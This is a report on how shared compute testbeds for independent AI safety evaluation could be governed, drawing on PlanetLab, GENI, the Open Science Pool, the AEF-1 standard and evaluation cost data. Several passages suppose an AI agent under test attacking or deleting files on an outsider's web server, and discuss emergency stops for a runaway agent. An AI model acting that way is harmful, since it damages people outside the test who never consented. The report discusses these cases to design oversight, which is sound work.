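# How shared compute testbeds for independent AI safety evaluation are governed

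## What a shared testbed is and what independent evaluation needs from it

A shared compute testbed is a pool of machines and software on which people who do not own the machines may run experiments. Several organisations often contribute to the pool. Network researchers and scientists in other fields have worked this way for more than two decades. People who test the safety of AI systems from outside the companies that build them now have a similar need, because thorough tests can cost more than a small group can pay. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the companies under evaluation and a few well-resourced countries control most of the necessary machines, data and model access.

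No publicly known testbed pools contributed compute specifically for outside safety testing. The evidence on how to govern such a testbed therefore comes from related practice in network research, scientific computing, medical AI and government AI testing.

### The parties, and what "central" means

A contributor supplies machines, cloud credits or money for compute. The operator runs the testbed from day to day and enforces its rules. The developer is the company or group that built the AI system under test. A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation that tests the system and is separate from the developer. An affected outsider has no account on the testbed and no contract with anyone involved in it. One example is the owner of a web server that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) attacks by mistake during a test.

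One organisation can hold two of these roles. The African research community Masakhane built Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Adan and colleagues, OpenAI gave free credits for the work and employed several of the co-authors, so it was both contributor and developer. Nothing in their account suggests that OpenAI interfered, but a team in that position knows that the company whose model it is testing can decline to renew the credits.

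In a centrally managed testbed, one operator sets the rules and allocates all the compute, whoever owns the machines. A federated testbed consists of separately run sites that accept one another's users under common rules, while each site keeps control of its own machines. "Central" can describe who owns the machines, who allocates computing time or who writes the rules, and a testbed can be central in one of these ways but not the others. Suppose ten universities each lend twenty servers. If a single office schedules every job on all 200, allocation is central even though ownership is dispersed. If each university decides how much time guests get on its own servers, but all ten apply the same admission procedure and code of conduct, only the rules are central and the testbed is federated.

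Ownership matters to an evaluator mainly because of preemption, which means stopping a guest's job so that the machine's owner can use it. If contributors have given up that right, the evaluator deals only with the operator. Otherwise, any one of ten owners could interrupt a test that needs two hundred machines for a week.

### One evaluation, from application to publication

A university group might want to measure how well a company's newest model can find and exploit flaws in computer systems. It applies to the testbed's operator, which checks who the applicants are, what they intend to do and whether their method is safe. The operator can refuse the application or leave it in a queue. Delay may do as much damage as refusal, because a result that arrives after the model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

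The project next receives an allocation, the amount of compute it may use. If a committee grants half of what the group requested, it changes the evaluation without changing its design, because the group will run fewer repeats or cut each attempt short.

The group also needs the model. If the developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the group can copy them to the testbed. Otherwise it needs the developer's consent, and the developer can refuse, set conditions, or provide only a version with safety filters that hide what the model could do without them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI companies, describes outside assessments as a complement to the companies' internal ones, to be used "where appropriate". SecureBio, an outside evaluator that tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions without safety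 filters or safety training. It says in its public report when it considers its access insufficient, which helps readers but does not oblige developers to provide more.

Once the test is running, a contributor can preempt the job, and the operator can halt it because the traffic looks like an attack, which is quite likely in a test of hacking ability. If the group reaches the model over the internet, the developer can also cut off the account. An interruption of a few hours may do little harm if the software saves its progress, but a lot if an agent has been working on one problem for two days.

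The group then writes up its results. SecureBio shows its reports to the developer before publication so that the developer can identify confidential business information for removal. It gives developers no authority to delete unfavourable findings, and it states whether any removal materially affects its conclusions. It also withholds details that could help someone build a weapon. Contributors may also attach their own terms. Adan and colleagues checked the published conditions of the credit schemes behind their African cases and found that none of the commercial schemes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. The Lacuna Fund, a philanthropic funder of datasets, required open data and public results.

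The affected outsider has no say at any of these points. The owner of the web server cannot refuse or delay the test, and may learn of it only from the damage.

### The AEF-1 conditions

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the public launch in San Diego, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluators working in the public interest. Its founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) records that the European AI Office endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

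As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 requires:

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally white-box access, that is, access to its internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs;
- enough compute for iterative and exploratory testing;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- analytic autonomy, meaning that the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

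The compute and time conditions are harder for a testbed to meet than they look, because evaluators often cannot know at the outset how much of either they will need. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British government institute's first year of testing, describes tests that grew in stages. The institute began with automated tests that took a few days. A surprising result led to one to two weeks of further work, including manual attempts to draw out the model's abilities. Worrying findings at that stage led to full attack testing by experts and sometimes studies with human subjects, which could take several weeks. If an operator fixed each project's allocation at admission, with no way to extend it, evaluators would be cut off just when they had found something that needed more testing.

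Analytic autonomy on borrowed machines also depends on keeping test tasks private and funding independent of results. SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks entirely private so that it can check whether a model does suspiciously better on the tasks that others have seen. Anyone who administers the machine on which those private tasks run might be able to read them, unless the testbed has technical means to prevent it. SecureBio also accepts payment from companies for the cost of some assessments, discloses it, and refuses any funding that depends on the results. A testbed whose contributors include developers would need at least the same funding rules.

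AEF-1 has a weakness as a standard for evaluators with fewer resources. Adan and colleagues point out that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the necessary infrastructure. They could apply AEF-1 to eight evaluations in their African sample, and none of the eight documented all its conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

### What an evaluation costs in compute

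The cost of running one mathematics benchmark is unusually well documented. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, presents a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI gave each AI model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and counted a problem as solved only if the model wrote a proof or disproof that a computer could check. At the full budget, 68 problems come to $20,400 per model, and Epoch AI reports roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

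Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Total spending on all attempts passed $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the benchmark run, and the number of problems solved at least once rose from two to five. The three additional problems are the interesting part:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
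| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each of those successes cost more than the $300 limit, and the model also failed each of those problems at least once. An evaluator who could afford only one attempt under that limit would have reported that the model could not solve them. The agent's set-up changed along with the budget, so the extra money may not explain the whole difference. Most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each, so spending more did not guarantee a solution.

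This was not a safety test, and many safety tests are far cheaper. But the same mistake is more serious when the ability being tested is breaking into a hospital's network, because the evaluator would have declared a dangerous model harmless. Repeated runs and generous limits guard against this mistake, but they are the first things an evaluator with a small allocation has to give up.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports spending at each model's standard API price, the rate for using the model over the internet. Donated servers would not have covered that spending. To evaluate models whose weights the developer keeps private, a shared testbed would need credits or money, or some arrangement for running the models on other machines.

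### Design authority and infrastructure authority

AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation that has already been arranged. The PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence), from Adan and colleagues, also covers the earlier arrangements that determine whether an evaluator can get and keep adequate access. Access covers the terms on which others provide resources, such as eligibility, duration and renewal. Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and fits the setting it claims to describe. Independence means that the evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue working without needing anyone's approval.

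Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to test it and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on. An evaluator may hold both, only one or neither.

| | Others hold infrastructure authority | The evaluator holds infrastructure authority |
|---|---|---|
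| **The evaluator holds design authority** | Dependent innovation: the evaluator designs the test but cannot run or sustain it alone | Constrained independence: the evaluator designs and runs the test, within the limits of its resources |
| **Others hold design authority** | Extractive collaboration: the evaluator contributes data or labour to other people's work | Execution without design: the evaluator runs tests that others designed |

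Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found three of the configurations. Execution without design appeared only in joint tests by national AI institutes. The African projects that controlled only their design reached partial independence at most. The IrokoBench team, for example, controlled the design of its language tests but drew its resources from five short-term sources. Only two projects reached high independence, and both controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. One of them, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, paid for by a foundation grant.

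The pattern is weaker evidence than it may appear. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the link between independence and infrastructure follows from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test. They also studied only twelve projects, working from public documents. The framework is more useful for diagnosing an arrangement than for predicting how it will turn out.

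One of the cases also suggests that independent evaluation needs more than compute. Researchers in Barcelona tested an AI system on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, and a single consumer-grade graphics card was enough. The hospitals supplied scans, while the design and analysis stayed in Spain. In Adan and colleagues' interpretation, the hospitals lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, which free machine time would not have supplied.

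The coding rule most useful for designing a testbed is the one for infrastructure authority. Adan and colleagues count this authority as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls the resources for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at will. A grant meets this test, but credits from a cloud company count only as partial. By the same reasoning, an allocation that the operator guarantees for six months is close to a grant, while one that a contributor may preempt at any time is closer to credits, even if both provide the same number of machine-hours. A guaranteed allocation does not also confer design authority. If the operator requires its own scoring software and lets evaluators add only their own questions, the evaluators have what Adan and colleagues call content authority, which means they contribute within a framework that someone else has set.

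### Four questions for every testbed

Independent evaluation depends on who allocates a testbed's compute, who decides which evaluators are admitted, and who can stop a test and for what reasons. Whoever allocates the compute determines whether an evaluator can repeat a test and investigate a surprising result. A developer that can veto applicants can choose its own evaluators. An operator needs the power to stop a test in an emergency, but a contributor with a commercial interest in the result might also use that power.

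PAAI has no dimension for who is responsible when an evaluation causes harm, and Adan and colleagues leave legal protections for auditors to later extensions of the framework. The owner of the damaged web server would have to work out whether to pursue the evaluator who wrote the test, the operator who admitted it, the contributor whose machine sent the traffic, or the developer whose model chose the target.

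## PlanetLab: contributed machines run by one operator

PlanetLab was a worldwide testbed for network research that ran from 2002 to 2020 on machines that universities and companies contributed. Many organizations owned the machines, but one operator, PlanetLab Central, administered them all. According to PlanetLab's archived website, the testbed had 1,353 machines at 717 sites in 48 countries at its peak, and more than 9,000 researchers used it over its lifetime.

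PlanetLab started informally in March 2002, when about thirty researchers met at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley and Intel's director of research offered to buy the first 100 servers. By October these were running at 42 sites, as PlanetLab's director, Larry Peterson of Princeton University, recalls in his farewell post, *It's Been a Fun Ride* (Systems Approach, 2020).

Researchers wanted PlanetLab's locations more than its processing power. A system for delivering web pages behaves differently on the real internet, with its congestion and failures, than inside one laboratory. To study such a system, they needed machines in many places that could exchange traffic with ordinary computers. That traffic could alarm people who had never heard of PlanetLab, and much of the testbed's governance developed in response to their complaints.

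### Two machines in exchange for the whole pool

An institution joined by signing a membership agreement and connecting at least two servers. Its researchers could then run experiments on every member's machines. Individuals could not join. PlanetLab's instructions (2007) required applicants to provide the signature of an official who could legally bind the institution, often a provost, and to name a principal investigator, an employee who accepted responsibility for the institution's researchers.

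Universities paid no fee, but companies paid dues in addition to contributing machines. PlanetLab's *Consortium* page shows what each class of member received. PlanetLab granted access in slices, each a share of many machines given to one experiment.

| Membership | Annual dues | Slices | Seat on the steering committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | $300,000 | Unlimited | Permanent |
| Full | $75,000 | 10 | Rotating |
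| Associate | $25,000 | 2 | None |
| Academic | None | 10 | By invitation |

Intel, Hewlett Packard and Google were charter members. The steering committee set policy, and the director ran the testbed day to day. Dues helped pay the support staff, but the US National Science Foundation covered the universities' share of the cost. It contributed more than $1 million a year, according to PlanetLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

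Many institutions joined PlanetLab and then let their machines lapse. *Experiences Building PlanetLab*, a 2006 conference paper by Peterson, Bavier and colleagues, reported that many registered machines were dead and that sites had never had a well-defined incentive to keep them running. Most of the dead machines were at sites that no longer had active slices, and only 12 sites had slices but no working machine. Free riding was therefore rare. More often, an institution lost interest in the testbed and stopped maintaining its machines.

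The operator could also restrict a site's access if its machines stayed down. Under the procedure in PlanetLab's *How Monitor Works*, a program emailed a site's technical contact once a machine had been down for more than a week. If nothing changed, the site lost the ability to create slices a week later, and a week after that the program disabled all its existing ones. This penalty could only influence institutions that were using the pool, since a site with no experiments had nothing to lose.

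### How researchers got a slice, and how much compute came with it

A slice was a set of virtual machines, one on each server the researcher selected. A virtual machine is an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer, so dozens of experiments could share one server without reading each other's files. Researchers could install almost any software in their virtual machines.

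PlanetLab Central checked each institution before admitting it, then left the institution's principal investigator to choose people and projects by approving user accounts and creating slices. This arrangement is attractive for an independent evaluator because no central committee ranks proposals or asks which company's product a project will examine. It also depends on how carefully a busy professor does the job. *Securing the PlanetLab Distributed Testbed*, a 2004 paper by Brett, Bowman and colleagues, who helped to secure the system, reports evidence that some principal investigators shared their passwords.

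Slices originally had no end date. After a security breach, the operator gave them a finite lifetime, and some users responded with a contest to create the longest-lived slice. PlanetLab Europe, the sister testbed, set the lifetime at two months with unlimited renewals, according to its *Limitations* page. Expiry on those terms removes abandoned projects and does little harm to active ones, as long as someone remembers to renew them.

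A new slice carried no guaranteed amount of compute. PlanetLab had far fewer resources than its users wanted, so the operator let everyone in and divided each machine among whoever was active on it. As of 2006 the main limits were these:

| Resource | Ordinary limit | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | An equal share of unreserved time among active slices | Every slice slowed down |
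| Memory | No fixed amount | A watchdog program reset the slice using the most memory |
| Disk | 5 gigabytes per machine | The operator granted more case by case |
| Outgoing traffic | A daily quota, for example 16 gigabytes | The slice's sending speed fell until midnight |

Peterson, Bavier and their co-authors found that the system held up reasonably well. The average machine's processor was busy all the time, yet a test program could still get at least 20 percent of the processor on half the machines. Memory caused more disruption. The watchdog typically reset three or four virtual machines a day across the whole testbed, but it reset 200 in the two weeks before one conference deadline.

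Equal sharing suits a network service that can shift its work to a quieter machine, but it is a poor fit for AI evaluations. If an AI agent has 72 hours to find a flaw in some software and its machine runs at a fifth of normal speed, the agent gets less done, so its score depends partly on who else was using the testbed that week. A large model also needs a fixed amount of memory to run at all, which an equal share might not provide. Demand could peak around the release of an important new model, as it did on PlanetLab before conference deadlines.

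PlanetLab did offer some firmer allocations. A reservation service called Sirius set aside capacity for one-hour experiments, and a site that contributed more than its two required machines could give the surplus to slices it favoured. One-hour reservations are much too short for tests that take weeks. Letting contributors allocate their surplus would allow them to decide which evaluators received dependable compute, even though they had no say over which ones the testbed admitted.

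### Four assumptions about trust

By 2006 more than 300 organisations owned machines and more than 300 research groups wanted to use them. Direct agreements between every owner and every group would have meant about 90,000 separate relationships. PlanetLab Central stood in the middle instead, and Peterson (2008), in *Understanding and Resolving Conflicts on PlanetLab*, sets out the four assumptions on which this arrangement rested:

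- PlanetLab Central trusted a researcher who had shown who they were and that they intended to follow good practice. It expressed this trust by issuing credentials.
- The researcher trusted PlanetLab Central to create slices and to make sure that nobody else could install or change the software in them.
- The contributor, which PlanetLab called a hosting site, trusted PlanetLab Central to manage its machines, to keep slices from interfering with one another and to limit what they could do.
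- PlanetLab Central trusted the host to keep the machines physically secure and not to work around the operator's controls.

None of the four required a host to trust a researcher, or even to know the researcher's name. This is useful for evaluators because a contributor that doesn't deal with them directly has fewer chances to pressure them.

Hosts had to give PlanetLab's operator extensive control over the machines they contributed. PlanetLab's *Hosting Requirements* gave the operations team "root" access (complete administrative control) and denied it to the hosts' own administrators. Hosts also had to place the machines outside their firewalls and leave the traffic unfiltered. They could still cap outgoing bandwidth, inspect traffic records and, because the machines were in their buildings, unplug them.

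An attack before the end of 2004 tested this concentration of control. Someone obtained a key to an account that lacked the usual isolation, logged in to a number of machines and took them over. PlanetLab Central forced the entire testbed into a safe state within ten minutes of hearing about the attack. Brett and colleagues also report that the security review that followed identified the operator itself as a weak point, because an intruder who broke into PlanetLab Central could have compromised every machine. The operator of an AI testbed would want the same ability, so that it could stop a runaway agent everywhere at once. Evaluators would want written limits on when the operator may use it, because using it would also end every other test in progress.

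### Responsibility on paper

Under the membership agreement, the researcher who created an experiment and the researcher's home institution were responsible for the experiment's behaviour. Neither the hosts nor PlanetLab Central was responsible for the slices on the hosts' machines. PlanetLab Europe's user guide made principal investigators legally responsible for the slices they created.

This required the operator to be able to trace any traffic to a person. Peterson, Muir and colleagues (2006), in *PlanetLab Architecture*, call this principle a "chain of responsibility". They expected the system to identify who was responsible for a bad event, but not to prevent every one.

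A contract of this kind binds only the parties who sign it. The agreement made the researcher's institution responsible for the experiment, but outsiders who received unwanted traffic usually complained to the host, because the traffic carried the host's internet address. The host could stop the traffic from its machine within a minute by switching it off.

### From complaint to recovery

Peterson's 2008 paper is the fullest account of how PlanetLab handled complaints. He directed the testbed, so the paper gives the operator's side of each dispute, but he is candid about the ones that went badly. A typical case went through the following steps.

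1. An outsider noticed unwanted traffic and contacted the host, which forwarded the complaint to PlanetLab Central. The outsider could also type the machine's address into a web browser and reach a page, open to anyone, that helped to trace the traffic and formulate a complaint.
2. PlanetLab Central searched its audit records. In the version that operated in 2004, software on each machine labelled every packet of data with the slice that had sent it, and summarised the connections every five minutes. The records led to a slice, and the slice led to a researcher's email address.
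3. PlanetLab Central asked the researcher for an explanation. It could suspend the slice until the researcher corrected the problem, while other experiments on the same machines carried on.
4. The researcher changed the experiment, or used its logs to find out whether a member of the public had abused the service. PlanetLab Central could also add the complainant to a list of addresses that its machines would never contact again.
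5. PlanetLab Central persuaded the host to keep its machines connected, or to reconnect them. Some hosts had already disconnected them before anyone had investigated.

The last step took the most diplomacy. One experiment could send traffic from many sites at once, so a single angry recipient might cause several hosts to disconnect at the same time. PlanetLab Central and the researchers at each host, who wanted to keep their access, worked together to convince local security staff that the benefits outweighed the risk.

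Some complaints were out of proportion to the harm. One site threatened legal action after receiving three probe messages. Another experiment sent a small internet provider about two requests per second for a few days, and the provider threatened legal action and attacked PlanetLab Central. PlanetLab Central blocked further contact with the provider's site and had the researchers make their experiment less aggressive, but the provider's owner was never satisfied. Other complaints were reasonable, because some experiments tried to open connections to long ranges of addresses in a way that any administrator would read as an attack.

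PlanetLab also tried to prevent complaints. Researchers had to build up an experiment slowly and show that it ran without trouble at their own institution before they moved it to other people's machines. The acceptable use policy told them to consider what their own network administrator would say about the experiment. The operator could take away a researcher's slice or an institution's membership for violations, but by late 2004 it had not revoked any user's access.

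The outsiders had more standing here than the owner of the damaged web server in the earlier example, since they could find out who had sent the traffic and demand that it stop. But they could not require senders to ask permission first, because PlanetLab held that connecting a machine to the public internet implies accepting some contact from strangers.

JANET, the network that connects British universities, was stricter. A British court decision had suggested that putting a machine online does not authorise every kind of traffic to it, so JANET asked PlanetLab Central to limit experiments on JANET-connected machines, as far as possible, to addresses that advertised the relevant service. Letting people opt out afterwards works tolerably well for a few stray packets, but it is little help to someone whose files an AI agent has already deleted.

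### Why hosts could object but not choose

PlanetLab Central let a host refuse an experiment it objected to, but did not let it choose in advance which experiments to accept. The software could block individual slices at individual sites, but Peterson, Bavier and their co-authors admit that the operator deliberately did not advertise this capability. They say it wanted to "unionize" the research community, so that a host would take all the experiments, even the risky ones, or none.

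The reasoning was that selective hosting would spread. If one university refused measurement studies because they attracted complaints, its neighbour would receive more of the complaints and have a stronger reason to refuse the studies too. Researchers with unpopular projects would have only a handful of machines, while the hosts that had turned them away could still use the whole pool. PlanetLab Central's main argument to a reluctant host was that the host's researchers could use everyone else's machines because the host let well-behaved researchers from elsewhere use its own.

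The rule was less strict in practice. A few researchers agreed to keep their services off the machines of a host that objected, and PlanetLab Central preferred these voluntary withdrawals because they set no precedent. Under the hosting requirements, PlanetLab would support a site's own restrictions where possible, but it might have to remove the site's machines if the restrictions conflicted with the purpose of the testbed. Potential embarrassment to a host was not a valid reason to shut down an experiment if the research was defensible.

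An evaluator would value that last rule highly, because a company might fear being embarrassed by a test of its model. But PlanetLab's solidarity depended partly on its hosts' ignorance. Peterson concedes that virtually no host understood the implications of membership until complaints began to arrive. The organisers had asked universities' vice presidents for research, rather than their chief information officers, for permission to install the machines, which he calls a "happy mistake" in the farewell post. By the time the security staff understood what was happening, it was too late. Companies that contribute expensive AI hardware would have their lawyers read the terms first, so an all-or-none rule would have to be in the contract.

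### The BitTorrent dispute

One experiment showed how assigning responsibility to an institution could fail even when the institution was willing to stand behind its researcher. The study measured how fast data travelled to different parts of the internet. PlanetLab machines joined BitTorrent swarms, which are groups of computers that exchange pieces of a file, and downloaded the first few kilobytes of each file. These fragments were too small to use as films or music.

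Some of the partial downloads still triggered copyright complaints from the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body. The complaints went to the officials at each host who handled notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US online copyright law. These officials immediately ordered their PlanetLab machines offline.

The lawyers at the researcher's own institution were prepared to defend the study if it ran on that institution's machines, but other hosts were unwilling to accept the same risk. PlanetLab Central concluded that it would lose too many sites if the experiment ran across the whole testbed, so it did not allow this. After negotiation, the company that monitored the internet for the film studios later agreed to exempt PlanetLab's machines from its complaints. Peterson still judged that the threat of copyright action had a chilling effect on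 many universities.

The researcher's institution had accepted responsibility under the membership agreement, but it could not remove the legal threat to the hosts. A complaint was enough to make hosts withdraw their machines, without anyone having to show that the study was unlawful. A promise to defend a study does little for a host that receives a complaint unless it also covers the host, for example by paying its legal costs.

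The decision also showed the practical limit of the all-or-none rule. PlanetLab Central approved an experiment if it was technically defensible and unlikely to cause a significant number of sites to disconnect. Hosts could therefore block an experiment if enough of them were nervous about it, though no single host had a veto. A scientifically valuable study could be confined to its home institution because of how lawyers at other institutions reacted to it. That was a serious loss for this kind of study, since PlanetLab existed to let researchers measure the internet from many places.

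### What an AI testbed could borrow

PlanetLab's audit trail and its ability to suspend individual slices would transfer most easily to a testbed for AI safety evaluation. An AI agent with internet access may send traffic that its evaluator did not foresee, and an operator that can trace the traffic to one project can stop that project without stopping the rest. PlanetLab's records linked connections to slices. To explain why an agent attacked a particular server, an evaluator would also need a log of the agent's instructions and actions.

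Admission by institution would also work for an AI safety testbed, but requiring members to contribute servers would exclude many of the groups it should serve. Most university departments could afford a pair of ordinary servers. Servers that can run a large AI model cost far more, and a small nonprofit evaluator may own none. A testbed that wanted such groups would have to let them use the pool without contributing to it.

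The reciprocity argument is weaker still when the contributor is an AI developer. PlanetLab's hosts tolerated complaints because their own researchers needed the other hosts' machines. A large developer already has its own compute and can test its models privately, so it would lose very little by withdrawing its machines from an evaluators' pool over a study it disliked. A fixed-term contract would have to keep the developer in the pool, as reciprocity kept the universities in PlanetLab. PlanetLab Europe's agreement would not have been enough, because it allowed any member to leave for any reason on thirty days' notice.

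Developers would also bring a conflict of interest that PlanetLab seldom faced. Most of its experiments tested the researchers' own software or measured the internet, though some may well have measured networks operated by members such as AT&T and France Telecom. Hosts usually objected to experiments because of complaints or bandwidth, and seldom because the results might damage their products. On an AI testbed, a company with a permanent seat on the steering committee would help write the rules for tests of its own models. Peterson welcomed commercial involvement on the condition that it did not prevent "the unrestricted flow of research findings". An AI testbed would need at least that condition, and would probably also have to keep developers out of decisions about admission and suspension.

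PlanetLab's protection of secrets was also too weak for this purpose. Members could run proprietary software in a slice without showing it to anyone, but the software under test was usually the researcher's own or a research prototype, so a leak would have done limited damage. The operator had complete control of every machine, hundreds of hosts had physical possession of them, and the acceptable use policy told users to assume that others would monitor and log their traffic. A developer would be unlikely to put an unreleased model's weights on these machines, and an evaluator would have similar doubts about confidential test questions. Models with published weights, tested on public questions, would raise neither problem.

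Finally, PlanetLab's rules discouraged some of the work AI evaluators most need to do. They prohibited systematic scans of other people's networks and attempts to hack the testbed's machines, even in authorised security exercises. A test of an AI model's hacking ability would need a closed network with imitation targets, which PlanetLab was never meant to provide. Peterson also held that the time saved by running on 1,000 machines at once did not justify an experiment that drew substantive complaints. An AI evaluator with hundreds of attempts to run before a model's release may apply to a testbed mainly to save time.

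### Closure

PlanetLab shut down at the end of May 2020. In the announcement, Peterson attributed the timing to the departure of the last major group of users, from the network measurement project MeasurementLab, which had moved to new infrastructure. Peterson recalled subpoenas and copyright notices from PlanetLab's eighteen years, but did not blame the closure on a lawsuit or a loss of funding. Legal disputes had restricted individual experiments but had not ended the testbed. However, contributors to a pool that depends on reciprocity have little reason to stay once their researchers have somewhere better to work.

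The operator had doubted for years that one central body could manage such a system indefinitely. Peterson, Bavier and their co-authors concluded in 2006 that PlanetLab had needed a single trusted intermediary to attract enough members at the start, but that separate testbeds would have to federate for it to grow further. PlanetLab Europe, which had its own management and had federated with the original, stayed open after the American testbed closed.

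## GENI and the Open Science Pool: owners keep control of their machines

GENI and the Open Science Pool, two American systems for sharing research machines, let the owners keep control, whereas PlanetLab's hosts gave one operator complete control of their machines. The Global Environment for Network Innovations (GENI) was a network-research testbed funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its sites ran their own machines but accepted users vetted by a common authority. In the Open Science Pool (OSPool), universities and laboratories lend spare computing capacity to scientists elsewhere and may take it back at any time.

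### A request to GENI, step by step

GENI needed a trusted intermediary for the same reason PlanetLab did. Brinn, Berman and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as the Foundation of Resource Exchange in GENI*, point out that direct agreements between every user and every owner do not scale. An intermediary needs only one agreement with each party. GENI's intermediary, the clearinghouse, vouched for people and sites but did not run the machines.

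A student who wanted machines at several sites went through these steps:

1. The federation checked who the student was and that a qualified project lead, usually a member of a university's faculty, supervised the work. It then issued a certificate, a signed digital file that proved the student's identity to every site.
2. The student's professor set up a project. Under GENI's policy the professor was accountable for everything its members did with the machines.
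3. The student created a slice within the project and asked for a credential, a signed statement of what the student was allowed to do with that slice.
4. The student's software sent the certificate and the credential to each site. The site verified the signatures and applied its own policy, which might limit how much capacity outsiders could have.
5. The site allocated the machines and, according to a presentation by GENI (2014), logged the allocation with a shared operations centre.

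This arrangement differs from PlanetLab's in that each site applies its own policy check. In *An Architecture For International Federation of Network Testbeds*, Ricci, Wong and colleagues describe the part of GENI that they built at the University of Utah. They write that a site that recognises another site's users does not have to grant everything those users ask for. Trust also did not have to be mutual, so site A could accept site B's users while B turned A's away.

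Each site could see the user's full identity and home institution in the signed files, and could base its policy on either. A company that contributed machines to a federation like GENI could therefore write a rule against one particular evaluator, whereas a PlanetLab host did not need to know a researcher's name. Few sites seem to have written elaborate rules. Brinn and colleagues reported in 2015 that most still relied on the federation's credentials alone, although campus IT managers had asked for a way to set quotas for outsiders.

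A user could not book machines at several sites in one step. They had to ask each site what was free, request a ticket (a promise of particular machines) from each, and then redeem the tickets. While they were collecting a ticket from one site, someone else could take the last suitable machine at another. Ricci and colleagues accepted this weakness because users seldom competed for the same machines. Users probably would compete often for the graphics processors that run large AI models.

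Responsibility for an experiment also had two layers. The professor was accountable as project lead, and the university, research group or government agency that issued the slice's name agreed to be responsible for what happened within the slice.

### The emergency stop

If an experiment caused trouble, GENI's operations centre at Indiana University could ask a site to shut the experiment down, and the site's administrator would do so. Each site had to have a procedure for handling these requests but could write its own. GENI's *Example Procedure for Site Operator Response to Emergency Stop Request* gave the administrator one hour to acknowledge the request. If the operations centre didn't specify what to shut down, the administrator could stop everything the experiment was running at that site.

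GENI's *Detailed test plan for IG-ADM-4* (2013) records a drill at one site on 7 March 2013. A complaint reached the operations centre at 3:00 p.m., and the centre contacted the site at 3:11. The administrator acknowledged the request two minutes later and shut the experiment down at 3:17. Its traffic stopped, and other experiments at the site were unaffected.

Seventeen minutes was probably close to the best possible result, because the participants had agreed on the date in advance and the centre did not check the complainant's identity. An earlier dry run, which included verification by telephone, took 52 minutes to end one slice, according to GENI's *Document Emergency Stop mechanisms proposed for Spiral 2*.

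An early GENI draft of the procedure called for administrators to freeze an experiment without destroying it, so that the researcher could find out what had gone wrong. The command used in the 2013 drill tore down the experiment's virtual machines instead. If an AI agent had just attacked a stranger's server, tearing down its virtual machines could destroy some of the evidence of why it did so. Evaluators on such a testbed would need to store the agent's logs where the emergency stop could not erase them.

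GENI could stop an experiment faster than it could ban a person. In 2015 it was still planning to publish a list of cancelled certificates, which would let every site reject a banned user at once. Brinn and colleagues wrote that the lack of such a list had not yet been a major concern.

### Closure, and the federation of PlanetLab's operators

GENI shut down on 1 August 2023, after more than a decade. In its closing notice, GENI expected most users to move to FABRIC, a testbed that also has National Science Foundation funding and lets researchers program the network itself.

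PlanetLab Europe is an example of federation between operators rather than owners. A tutorial by PlanetLab Europe describes separate operators for the United States, Europe and Japan, each with its own accounts and machines. Members in each region signed a local agreement that set out their responsibilities and liabilities, and the operators linked the regions by formally trusting one another. A university that joined in Europe could use the entire PlanetLab system.

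Each university still handed its machines to a regional operator, so the universities themselves gained no autonomy from this arrangement. But it kept liability questions within a regional contract, which could matter to AI evaluators in different countries who want to share machines without placing them all under one country's operator.

### How a job reaches a lent machine in the OSPool

A researcher on the OSPool logs in to an access point, a server for submitting jobs, and states how many processors and how much memory and disk space each job needs. HTCondor, the pool's scheduling software, finds a suitable machine, so the researcher does not have to apply to a site.

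*OSPool Integration Process*, from OSG, the consortium behind the pool, describes how a university's machine joins. OSG places a pilot job in the queue of the university's own cluster, and the cluster's scheduler runs it when the university's rules allow. Once the pilot starts, it turns its share of the machine into an "execution point", which accepts researchers' jobs from the pool. A university can also start execution points itself with a software package that OSG supplies.

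OSG therefore needs only an ordinary account on the university's cluster, not the complete administrative control that PlanetLab demanded. Joining takes a one-hour meeting, some preparation and usually a single two-hour session to connect the machines. Contributors can also set conditions, which OSG emphasises when it recruits them. OSG's campus coordinator, Tim Cartwright, says universities lend idle machines because they want to take part in a national project (quoted in Goeking, 2024, *"Becoming part of something bigger" motivates campus contributions to the OSPool*).

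The Open Science Pool's access points serve researchers on projects at American academic, nonprofit and government institutions, according to OSG's *OSPool* page. An American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems could qualify, but a foreign one would need to join an American project. Cartwright (2026), in *A Proper Introduction to the OSPool*, says the pool is only for academic, nonprofit research and tells users to keep sensitive data and software off it. That warning would cover private test questions and a developer's unreleased weights.

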